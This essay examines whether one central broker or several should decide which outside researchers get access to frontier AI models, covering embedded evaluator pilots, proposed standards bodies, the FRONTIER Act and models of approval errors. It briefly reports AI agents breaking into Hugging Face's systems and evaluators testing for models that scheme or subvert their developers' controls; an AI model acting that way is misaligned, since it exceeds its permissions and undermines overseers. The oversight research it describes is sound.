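# One access broker or several: who should decide which outside researchers can study frontier AI models

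## What an access broker does and who grants access now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anyone with an account can question a released model and write about the answers, but studying its internal workings, or studying a model before its release, usually requires permission from the developer, the company that built it. An access broker is a body that stands between developers and outside researchers and handles some or all of that permission: who gets access, on what terms, where they work and what they may publish. One central broker could do this for everyone, or several could compete to do it.

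Suppose a university team wants to study the internal activations of an unreleased model, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. In older, public models, the team has found a pattern in the activations that tends to appear just before a false answer. It wants to know whether the same pattern appears in the unreleased model, which is much more capable. The team doesn't want to copy the model and needs access for only a few weeks. Before it can start, someone has to do five jobs.

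### Five jobs

Someone has to vet the team by checking that the applicants are who they claim to be, that they can handle sensitive material, that none of them works for a rival developer, and that the experiment won't produce something dangerous. Whoever does the vetting can wrongly approve a project or wrongly refuse one. Wrong refusals are much harder to notice, because nobody sees what the study would have found.

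The team and the developer also need a contract that settles what the team may see, who owns the results and who is responsible for a leak. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. In those excerpts, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the testers create or discover by using them. Under a contract like that, the university team's entire dataset would count as the developer's confidential information until the model was released.

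The university team then needs a place to do the work. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of them has a copy of the model, so no developer will send an unreleased model's weights to a university server. The team can go to the developer's machines, or both sides can agree on a secure facility. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one such facility, where AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. The hardware let both sides confirm which code would run before AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's weights went in. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which it then graded. The setup kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI. This works well for question-and-answer tests, but the university team wants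 to take out activations, which reveal more about a model than its answers do, so the two sides would have more to negotiate before approving any code.

Even a willing developer has limited computing power and a limited number of engineers who can help visitors. If ten researchers apply and there is room for two, somebody has to choose between them, and that choice will shape which questions get studied. Sometimes a developer can offer a form of access that takes fewer resources. For example, OpenAI wanted to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do by retraining gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was making public. It judged that few organisations outside the large developers had the infrastructure to run the experiments, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods instead of repeating the work. OpenAI says it changed the retraining procedure after their comments.

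Finally, someone reviews the paper before publication. The reviewer might find a trade secret, or a weakness that others could exploit before the developer fixes it. A reviewer employed by the developer might also flag findings that are merely embarrassing. OpenAI's 2025 terms required testers to get its written approval before publishing, which the company said was to check confidentiality and factual accuracy.

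### How much of the model, and how early

Researchers usually sort access into levels. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or the activations at certain layers. White-box access covers the weights and full internals, which lets a researcher alter or retrain the model. The university team needs at least grey-box access. A common way to test whether a pattern causes anything is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. If the team also wants to do this, it needs something close to white-box access.

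These levels describe only the model, not the company around it. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, added "outside-the-box" access, which includes things like documentation, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Much of what developers opened up in 2026 was of this kind. They also opened up raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, which ordinary users often can't see in full.

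The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it wrote that until recently outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the last saved version, shortly before release. By then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for a long time. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise during that internal use, and that many of them depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model can't assess.

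Apollo is an evaluator, which means it tests a particular model or developer and reports on that. The university team wants to answer its own question about how models work in general. METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do without human help, is also an evaluator. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations and labels most of them "partnership". The exceptions are three reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which needed nobody's consent because anyone can download the models' weights. An embedded evaluator goes further than a partnership and places its own staff inside the developer. A broker decides who else may test or study models, and does no testing itself. The access that developers granted in the autumn of 2026 went to evaluators.

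### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators. The first partner it announced, on 18 September, was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

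METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and mentioned early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access and free model use. In September, Anthropic had committed to "ongoing" access, with no end date.

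Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove material in categories the two agreed on beforehand, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, material under lawyer-client privilege and information about model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

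The first substantial report published after that announcement was subject to a broader redaction rule. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on site from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The work began two months before the October announcement, so an older agreement may explain why the rule covered "any non-public information" rather than a short list of categories. METR could still publish its headline estimate,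 that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

Before METR's staff had their October access, Gyges (2026) argued more sharply in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that it has no authority there that Anthropic couldn't revoke. On closeness, METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Refusing payment removes a financial conflict of interest but not these ties.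 The point about revocation seems the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove those examiners, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September. The programme that followed on 16 November was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies what goes on inside neural networks. OpenAI chose them and agreed a different scope with each.

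The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are unusually detailed. Its staff get six weeks, from early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI runs only internally, and can read:

- raw chains of thought
- selected internal alignment tests
- a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing
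- the documents in which OpenAI sets out its case that its models are safe

Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each member of the team after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment, and Transluce takes no fee.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of non-public information. The report cannot include anything about internal-only models, even though Transluce can examine them. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access or redactions. Transluce will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which matters because refusals normally leave no public record.

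Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Under the publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

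METR's project focuses on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at tasks and learns from the scores. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. There is preliminary agreement on a further assessment of the monitoring itself. Goodfire will analyse model internals, so its project is the closest of the four to what the university team wants. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published along the way, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

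Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. The limits on contact with employees worry Von Arx because employees are the people who tell outsiders what they have missed.

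OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the critics have the better case on whether Altman's promise has been kept, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and thought the four were well chosen, but he came to the same conclusion. OpenAI's terms have still improved since a year earlier, when testers needed written approval to publish. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers when a redaction has weakened their conclusions.

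### Does anyone act as a broker already?

Proposals for more orderly access are older than any of these programmes. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, matched kinds of research to the access each one needs and argued for research interfaces that give deeper access than the public ones. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers to commit to not suspending or suing people for probing their models in good faith. They also suggested that developers could let independent parties, such as universities, choose whom to admit. A report on outside access to closed models, produced by the consultancy AWO for Mozilla in the same year, also discussed the idea of an intermediary.

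The published terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes don't include an access broker. The developer picks the evaluator, deals with it directly and hosts the work. Some smaller scheme elsewhere may broker access to a frontier model.

Several bodies each do part of an access broker's job. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under. The standard helps with terms but does not grant anyone access. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can settle disputes, but it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it is hardly a third party. AVERI's enclave handled hosting for one kind of test. METR has worked with several companies in one exercise, which it intends to repeat. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on models and information that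 the participating developers shared for that exercise. However, METR did the testing itself and did not provide access to other researchers.

Anthropic aims to publish a plan by 15 December 2026 for how governments might support embedded evaluators. According to EconoTimes, it will cover who funds the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent. None of this fits a request like the university team's. The team can study models with public weights without permission, but then it can't answer its question about the newest systems. Or it can ask the developer for access, with no guarantee of getting it, and the company whose model it wants to study will do all five jobs.

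## What "one broker" and "several brokers" can mean

A broker could take over all five jobs from the developer or only some of them, and different brokers could take different jobs. If one government agency ran background checks on every applicant, three universities ran secure facilities, and each developer still negotiated its own contracts, the number of organizations would differ by job, so neither "one broker" nor "several brokers" would describe the whole system.

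Counting organisations can mislead even within a single job. If ten brokers all bought background checks from the same firm, a researcher whom that firm wrongly flagged would fail vetting at all ten. A single broker with two panels, either of which could approve a project, would give a researcher two chances. For each job, it helps to ask how many bodies decide independently and whether an applicant refused by one can try another.

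### Rivals, specialists, backups and national bodies

"Several brokers" can mean any of four arrangements, and the arguments for and against a central broker apply to some of them more than others.

Rivals offer the same service to the same clients, and the clients choose. The private verification firms in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would be rivals, because each developer would pick one from a list of licensed firms. If access brokers were rivals, the university team could take a refused proposal to a second broker. That would rescue some good projects that the first broker had wrongly refused, but it would also give dangerous projects more chances to be wrongly approved. A developer that disliked a broker's demands, say on the right to publish, could also go to a more accommodating broker. The worries about falling standards and weak bargaining power apply mostly to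 rivals, as does the hope that competition will make brokers faster and cheaper.

Specialist brokers divide the work by field. Anthropic's evaluators partly follow this pattern, with SecureBio assessing biological risks and METR assessing what models can do unaided. A broker that handled only biology could hire reviewers who know which experiments are dangerous, and it would probably wrongly approve or refuse fewer proposals than a general panel. But it would be the only broker for its field. After a refusal, the university team couldn't take its proposal to the biology broker unless it could pass the project off as biology. This arrangement therefore leaves little room for broker shopping, but it also does little to protect researchers from a reviewer who dislikes unusual research. It may also mean paying for several secure facilities.

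A backup does the main body's work when the main body can't, or repeats that work to check it. Clients don't choose which of the two they use, so they can't shop around. The case for a backup is that a sole broker might lose its funding, leak a model or fall out with a developer, and research would stop. To be useful then, the backup needs contracts, vetted staff and a secure facility already in place, and somebody has to pay for them while they sit idle.

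Sometimes one outside team has investigated an AI incident and nobody else could repeat its work. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe one such case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information.

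Each national body covers its own country. The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists the US government's testing centre as one of the institute's partners. Researchers can't easily choose between countries, though developers have some choice about which governments they cooperate with. Having several national bodies protects research against a change of policy in any one country, and each body can handle secrets that its government wouldn't share. The weak point is bargaining power, because a British broker that wants access to an American company's unreleased model has little to threaten the company with. Researchers in countries without such a body also have nobody to apply to.

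These arrangements can overlap. For example, two national brokers that accepted each other's background checks could stand in for one another in an emergency. The proposals that governments and companies made in 2026 also combine arrangements, and most of them concern testing, not research access.

### One standards body, funded by industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known plan for a single body in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a nonprofit that regulates US stockbroking firms, is funded by them, and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

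The AI version would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer those models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would test for signs of deception and for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs where national security is involved. Hassabis wants it to eventually develop its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

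His main reason is that the tests need frequent updates, perhaps every quarter, because companies are racing each other and, in his view, their models are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them. He also argues that the body would need a lot of money, mostly from industry, to hire top technical staff and run large-scale tests. That is an argument for pooling resources, though Hassabis doesn't compare one body with several. The plan also leaves room for more than one assessor, since the body could encourage outside auditors to help.

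The heads of the three leading developers seem to agree that they don't want testing split among many jurisdictions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI all favoured outside testing under one US-led system, rather than a patchwork of states or rival national regimes. A single system could still include many evaluators.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies then began talks, before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. By the end of the month the companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier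 AI* (Stan, 2026), the body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have.

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The current plan therefore keeps FINRA's industry funding but drops its government supervisor. A body can depend on the companies it judges even if it is independent of the White House. Some people would still count distance from the government as an advantage. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls.

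Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI does need guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised Trump against such a body. Both men run competitors of the three companies and have their own reasons to object. But Gomez's complaint would apply more strongly to an access broker than to a testing body, because three developers that jointly certified researchers could bar a critic from all their models with one decision.

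### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

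- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He thought it showed that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", and the text allows that laws may follow. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control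 standards and board reviews.

The accord lets each company choose its own auditor. All six could hire the same firm or different ones, and no outside body has to approve the choice. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" might also cover the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI already have. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as a duty to fix what the testers find. Under the accord, that duty falls to the company's own board.

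### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would go further by making outside checks compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July with four colleagues. The bill, H.R. 9925, is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the government would decide who may be an evaluator, and the developer would choose among those who qualify. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organisations". Applicants would have to describe their methods, staff qualifications and any subcontractors, and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Every "very large" developer (one with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years) would have to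 retain a licensed verifier. The verification section doesn't let the government assign a verifier for this routine work.

A verifier that developers like for its leniency would risk losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the verifier has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. The threat of revocation has to be the main deterrent to leniency, because the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

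Once retained, the verifier would have far stronger rights than the embedded evaluators have now. The developer must give it timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer can impose narrowly tailored security rules, and the verifier must describe any material limits on its access in its report. The verifier must report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer redacts the public version and must explain what it removed and why. If the Under Secretary or certain law officers think the developer removed too much, the Under Secretary can review the redactions against the full text, a power nobody has over the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic.

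Rubio-Licht describes the bill as requiring developers to embed evaluators. The bill's verification section requires ongoing assessment and access on request, which a verifier could manage without permanent staff inside the company.

The bill also provides for specialists and something close to a backup. A verifier may subcontract part of an assessment to an organisation with special expertise but remains responsible for the whole. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and the wording seems to allow a different verifier to do it. That would provide a second opinion, but it wouldn't keep a replacement ready in case a verifier collapsed.

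The bill, which OpenAI backs, allows many verifiers but aims for one national set of rules. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from adding their own obligations on auditing, verification and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, a clause aimed at laws such as California's SB 53. The sponsors argue in the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that a uniform national standard gives developers clear rules and that the heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. They evidently also want verifiers to compete, since the bill orders yearly reports to Congress on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and what stands in the way of a "competitive and robust" market.

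### Competing private regulators

The idea of licensed private firms competing to check AI companies is older than the bill. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI safety. In their scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators, and requires AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. Clark and Hadfield argued that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Private regulators competing for clients would have a reason to invest in better and cheaper methods, and the government would oversee them to make sure they still achieved its goals.

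The FRONTIER Act's verifiers closely resemble these private regulators. Fathom (2026), a group that advocates independent verification, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework for it so far. However, the bill leaves more of the rule-writing to the government, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for both developers' safety frameworks and the assessments. Verifiers could still compete on method beyond those minimums. Whether they would compete on quality or leniency depends largely on how well the government can tell a good assessment from a bad one, which is hard when the disasters in question are rare.

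### What carries over to research access

None of these proposals would give the university team access to an unreleased model. Hassabis would exempt universities' own non-frontier models from testing, but he doesn't discuss academics who want to study someone else's frontier model. The FRONTIER Act gives access for assessing a particular developer's safeguards, not for studying how models work in general. The team's best chance under the bill would be to become a verifier's subcontractor, but it would then have to fit its question into the assessment and accept the verifier's confidentiality duties.

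An access broker could still adopt the bill's checks on independence and funding, and its idea of having someone other than the developer review disputed redactions. A legal right of access would be even more useful, because without one a broker can only pass on what developers agree to give.

Vetting would be harder for an access broker than for a licensing office. A licence mostly covers an organisation and its methods, while a broker has to judge each project, because a trustworthy team can still propose a dangerous experiment. A broker would also have to ration access, since a great many researchers might want time on the same few models, whereas only a few very large developers would each need a verifier. None of these proposals has worked out how that rationing would work.

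It might not have to ration the deepest access for every project, though. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which they varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing capacity it had. More questions and more computing capacity helped more than deeper access when the task was measuring unfair treatment of two groups. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer that swapped in false answers. Lie detection, the task closest to the university team's project, fell in between. Access to a first hidden layer of the model helped a great deal, and going deeper added much less. The lie-detection tests used four models with public weights, all far smaller than today's frontier models, so the exact trade-offs may not hold at the frontier. If the pattern holds, a single high-security host could handle the projects that need deep access,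 while several lighter brokers handled the rest.

The table shows how each proposal handles the five jobs. Its entries describe arrangements for evaluators and auditors, and "open" means the published or reported terms don't settle the matter.

| Proposal | Vetting | Terms | Hosting | Rationing | Publication review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | One body does the testing and may bring in outside auditors | The body sets the test protocol | The body, with federal agencies and National Labs for security tests | Open | Open |
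| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | One body certifies auditors | The body sets testing standards; contracts open | Open | Open | Open |
| White House accord | Each company picks its own auditor | Each company and its auditor, with shared best practices to come | Open | Open | Auditors report to a board committee; publication open |
| FRONTIER Act | Government licenses verifiers; each developer picks one | Law and regulations set minimum terms | Mostly the developer, under limited security rules | Verifiers have a right of access; no provision for other researchers | Developer redacts; government can review disputes |
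| Regulatory markets | Government licenses rival private regulators; each company picks one | Government sets outcomes; private regulators set the details | Open | Open | Open |

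## Wrong approvals and wrong refusals under one gate or several

Better reviewers make fewer wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The number of these errors also depends on how many reviewers look at each project and how the system combines their verdicts.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two extreme ways of approving projects. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead as soon as any one gate approves it. In a "hierarchy", it goes ahead only if every gate approves it. Suppose there are n gates, and each independently approves a given project with probability p. A polyarchy refuses the project only if all n gates refuse it, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it approves the project with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A hierarchy approves it with probability pⁿ.

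Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the cases between requiring one approval and requiring all of them. A committee of n members admits a project if at least k of them approve it. If each member independently approves with probability p, a committee that requires two approvals out of three admits the project with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, because exactly two members can approve in three ways and all three in one.

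### Three gates, three rules

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A hundred teams apply for access to a frontier model. Eighty of the projects are sound and 20 are dangerous, but nobody can tell for certain which are which. Each gate approves 70% of the sound projects and 5% of the dangerous ones.

| Rule | Sound projects admitted (of 80) | Dangerous projects admitted (of 20) | Reviews carried out |
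|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 56 | 1 | 100 |
| Three gates, any one suffices | 78 | 2.9 | 168 |
| Three gates, two must approve | 63 | 0.15 | 236 |
| Three gates, all must approve | 27 | almost none | 196 |

The figures are averages, so 0.15 means roughly one dangerous project in every seven rounds of a hundred applications. The last column assumes that review stops once the outcome is certain. Under the two-of-three rule, for example, the third reviewer reads the proposal only when the first two disagree.

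The three-gate systems all use the same reviewers, yet one admits nearly three times as many sound projects as another, so the decision rule matters at least as much as the number of gates. Requiring two approvals out of three admits more sound projects and fewer dangerous ones than the single gate does. This works because each gate is right more often than not about both kinds of project, so a majority is right even more often. If reviewers approved only 40% of sound projects, perhaps because they distrusted unusual research, a majority of three would approve only 35%.

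The best rule depends on how much harm a dangerous project does compared with the good a sound project does. In this example, leaving aside the cost of the reviews, letting any gate approve is best when that ratio is below about 5.6, requiring two of three approvals is best from there to about 250, and requiring all three is best above that. Sah and Stiglitz proved that a committee should require more approvals when bad projects are more common or more harmful. If half of the hundred projects were dangerous, the two thresholds would fall to about 1.4 and 62.

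This arithmetic is the same whether the three gates belong to one organisation or three. One broker could put three reviewers on a panel and require two approvals. Three rival brokers would find that harder, because if each can grant access by itself, any one approval suffices unless they all agree to a different rule. The two-approval rule, which does best over the widest range here, is therefore easier for a single broker to adopt, or for several brokers following common rules in a federated arrangement.

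### When the gates share their mistakes

The illustration assumes that three reviewers of the same dangerous project each have an independent 5% chance of missing the danger. Real reviewers read the same application, may have trained in the same departments, and might all consult the same expert. If their verdicts always matched, three gates would give the same result as one under every rule, admitting 56 sound projects and one dangerous one.

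Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reviewers share one verdict on a random half of the projects and judge the rest independently. When any approval suffices, the system now admits about 67 sound projects instead of 78, and 1.9 dangerous ones instead of 2.9, so shared mistakes make it both stricter and safer. They make a two-of-three panel worse on both measures. It admits about 59 sound projects instead of 63, and 0.57 dangerous ones instead of 0.15, nearly four times as many. A central broker that wants the benefit of a panel therefore needs reviewers from different backgrounds who record their verdicts before they talk to each other.

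### The case against many gates

Independent judgment is most worrying when a single approval can do lasting damage. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who can each take some action alone and who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, the highest estimate determines whether anyone takes it.

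The formula is the same as for Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Nobody in the model is biased or selfish, so choosing brokers for their integrity would not solve the problem.

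The curse affects access brokers only if more than one of them reviews the same dangerous work. That can happen when a refused team applies to another broker, or when two teams independently propose the same experiment to different brokers. For example, both teams might propose testing a method for removing a model's safeguards that would also work on other models. Once one team publishes the method, the other broker's refusal has achieved nothing. Specialist brokers largely avoid this problem because each is the only one in its field.

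Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies, one of which is for people who know that others could also act to demand a higher estimated value before acting. In a version where the actions' true values also vary, with the same spread as the errors, the best threshold rises from zero for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Rival brokers could do the same, but each would need to know how many others might approve the project and trust them to be equally strict. Another remedy is to let one person decide, and the paper's deliberately silly example is the tallest. That removes the group's bias towards action but leaves it exposed to the tallest person's own errors. A majority vote does better in the paper's five-person comparison, coming close to the result of perfect knowledge. A lone broker with a single reviewer resembles the tallest person deciding, and a good panel would bring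 it closer to the majority vote.

The authors accept that history poses a problem for their proposal, because much of what people now call progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed. They answer that other pressures may have kept independent action too low in the past, so that the curse happened to push it nearer the right level. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses their concession about history against them.

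That answer matters for research access because the present system leans towards refusal. The paper points out that the curse also works in reverse: when everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic person decides, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. Today a developer can veto any study of its unreleased models. If projects also needed a broker's approval, and both the broker and the developer judged like the gates in the illustration, only 39 of the 80 sound projects would get through. Several rival brokers would prevent some of these wrong refusals, but only if the developers had agreed in advance to accept a broker's decision.

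I would be most concerned about the curse for white-box access to the most capable models, where a leak of the weights can't be undone. A wrong approval does much less harm for a short study that uses only inputs and outputs, which is easier to stop if it goes wrong.

### The case against one shared judge

Critics of a single judge usually talk about monoculture, where many institutions rely on the same methods or judges, so their errors coincide. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared judge can lower the overall quality of the choices even when it is more accurate than any of the judges it replaces.

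In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The model also applies to two brokers that each have one research slot to fill. If both use the shared ranking, the second slot goes to its runner-up. If the second broker ranks the applicants itself, it may have a different favourite. Under the conditions of the proof, that favourite is better on average than the runner-up on an equally accurate shared list. This advantage can outweigh a small gain in accuracy. Yet each firm may do better for itself by switching to the algorithm whatever the other does, so both switch and end up worse off.

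The effect is real but seems small. In one of their examples with three candidates, the shared algorithm lowered the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of how people rank things, sharing a judge makes no difference. With some patterns of error and a larger pool of candidates, the second firm does better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. A shared judge that is much more accurate than the others will usually be worth having.

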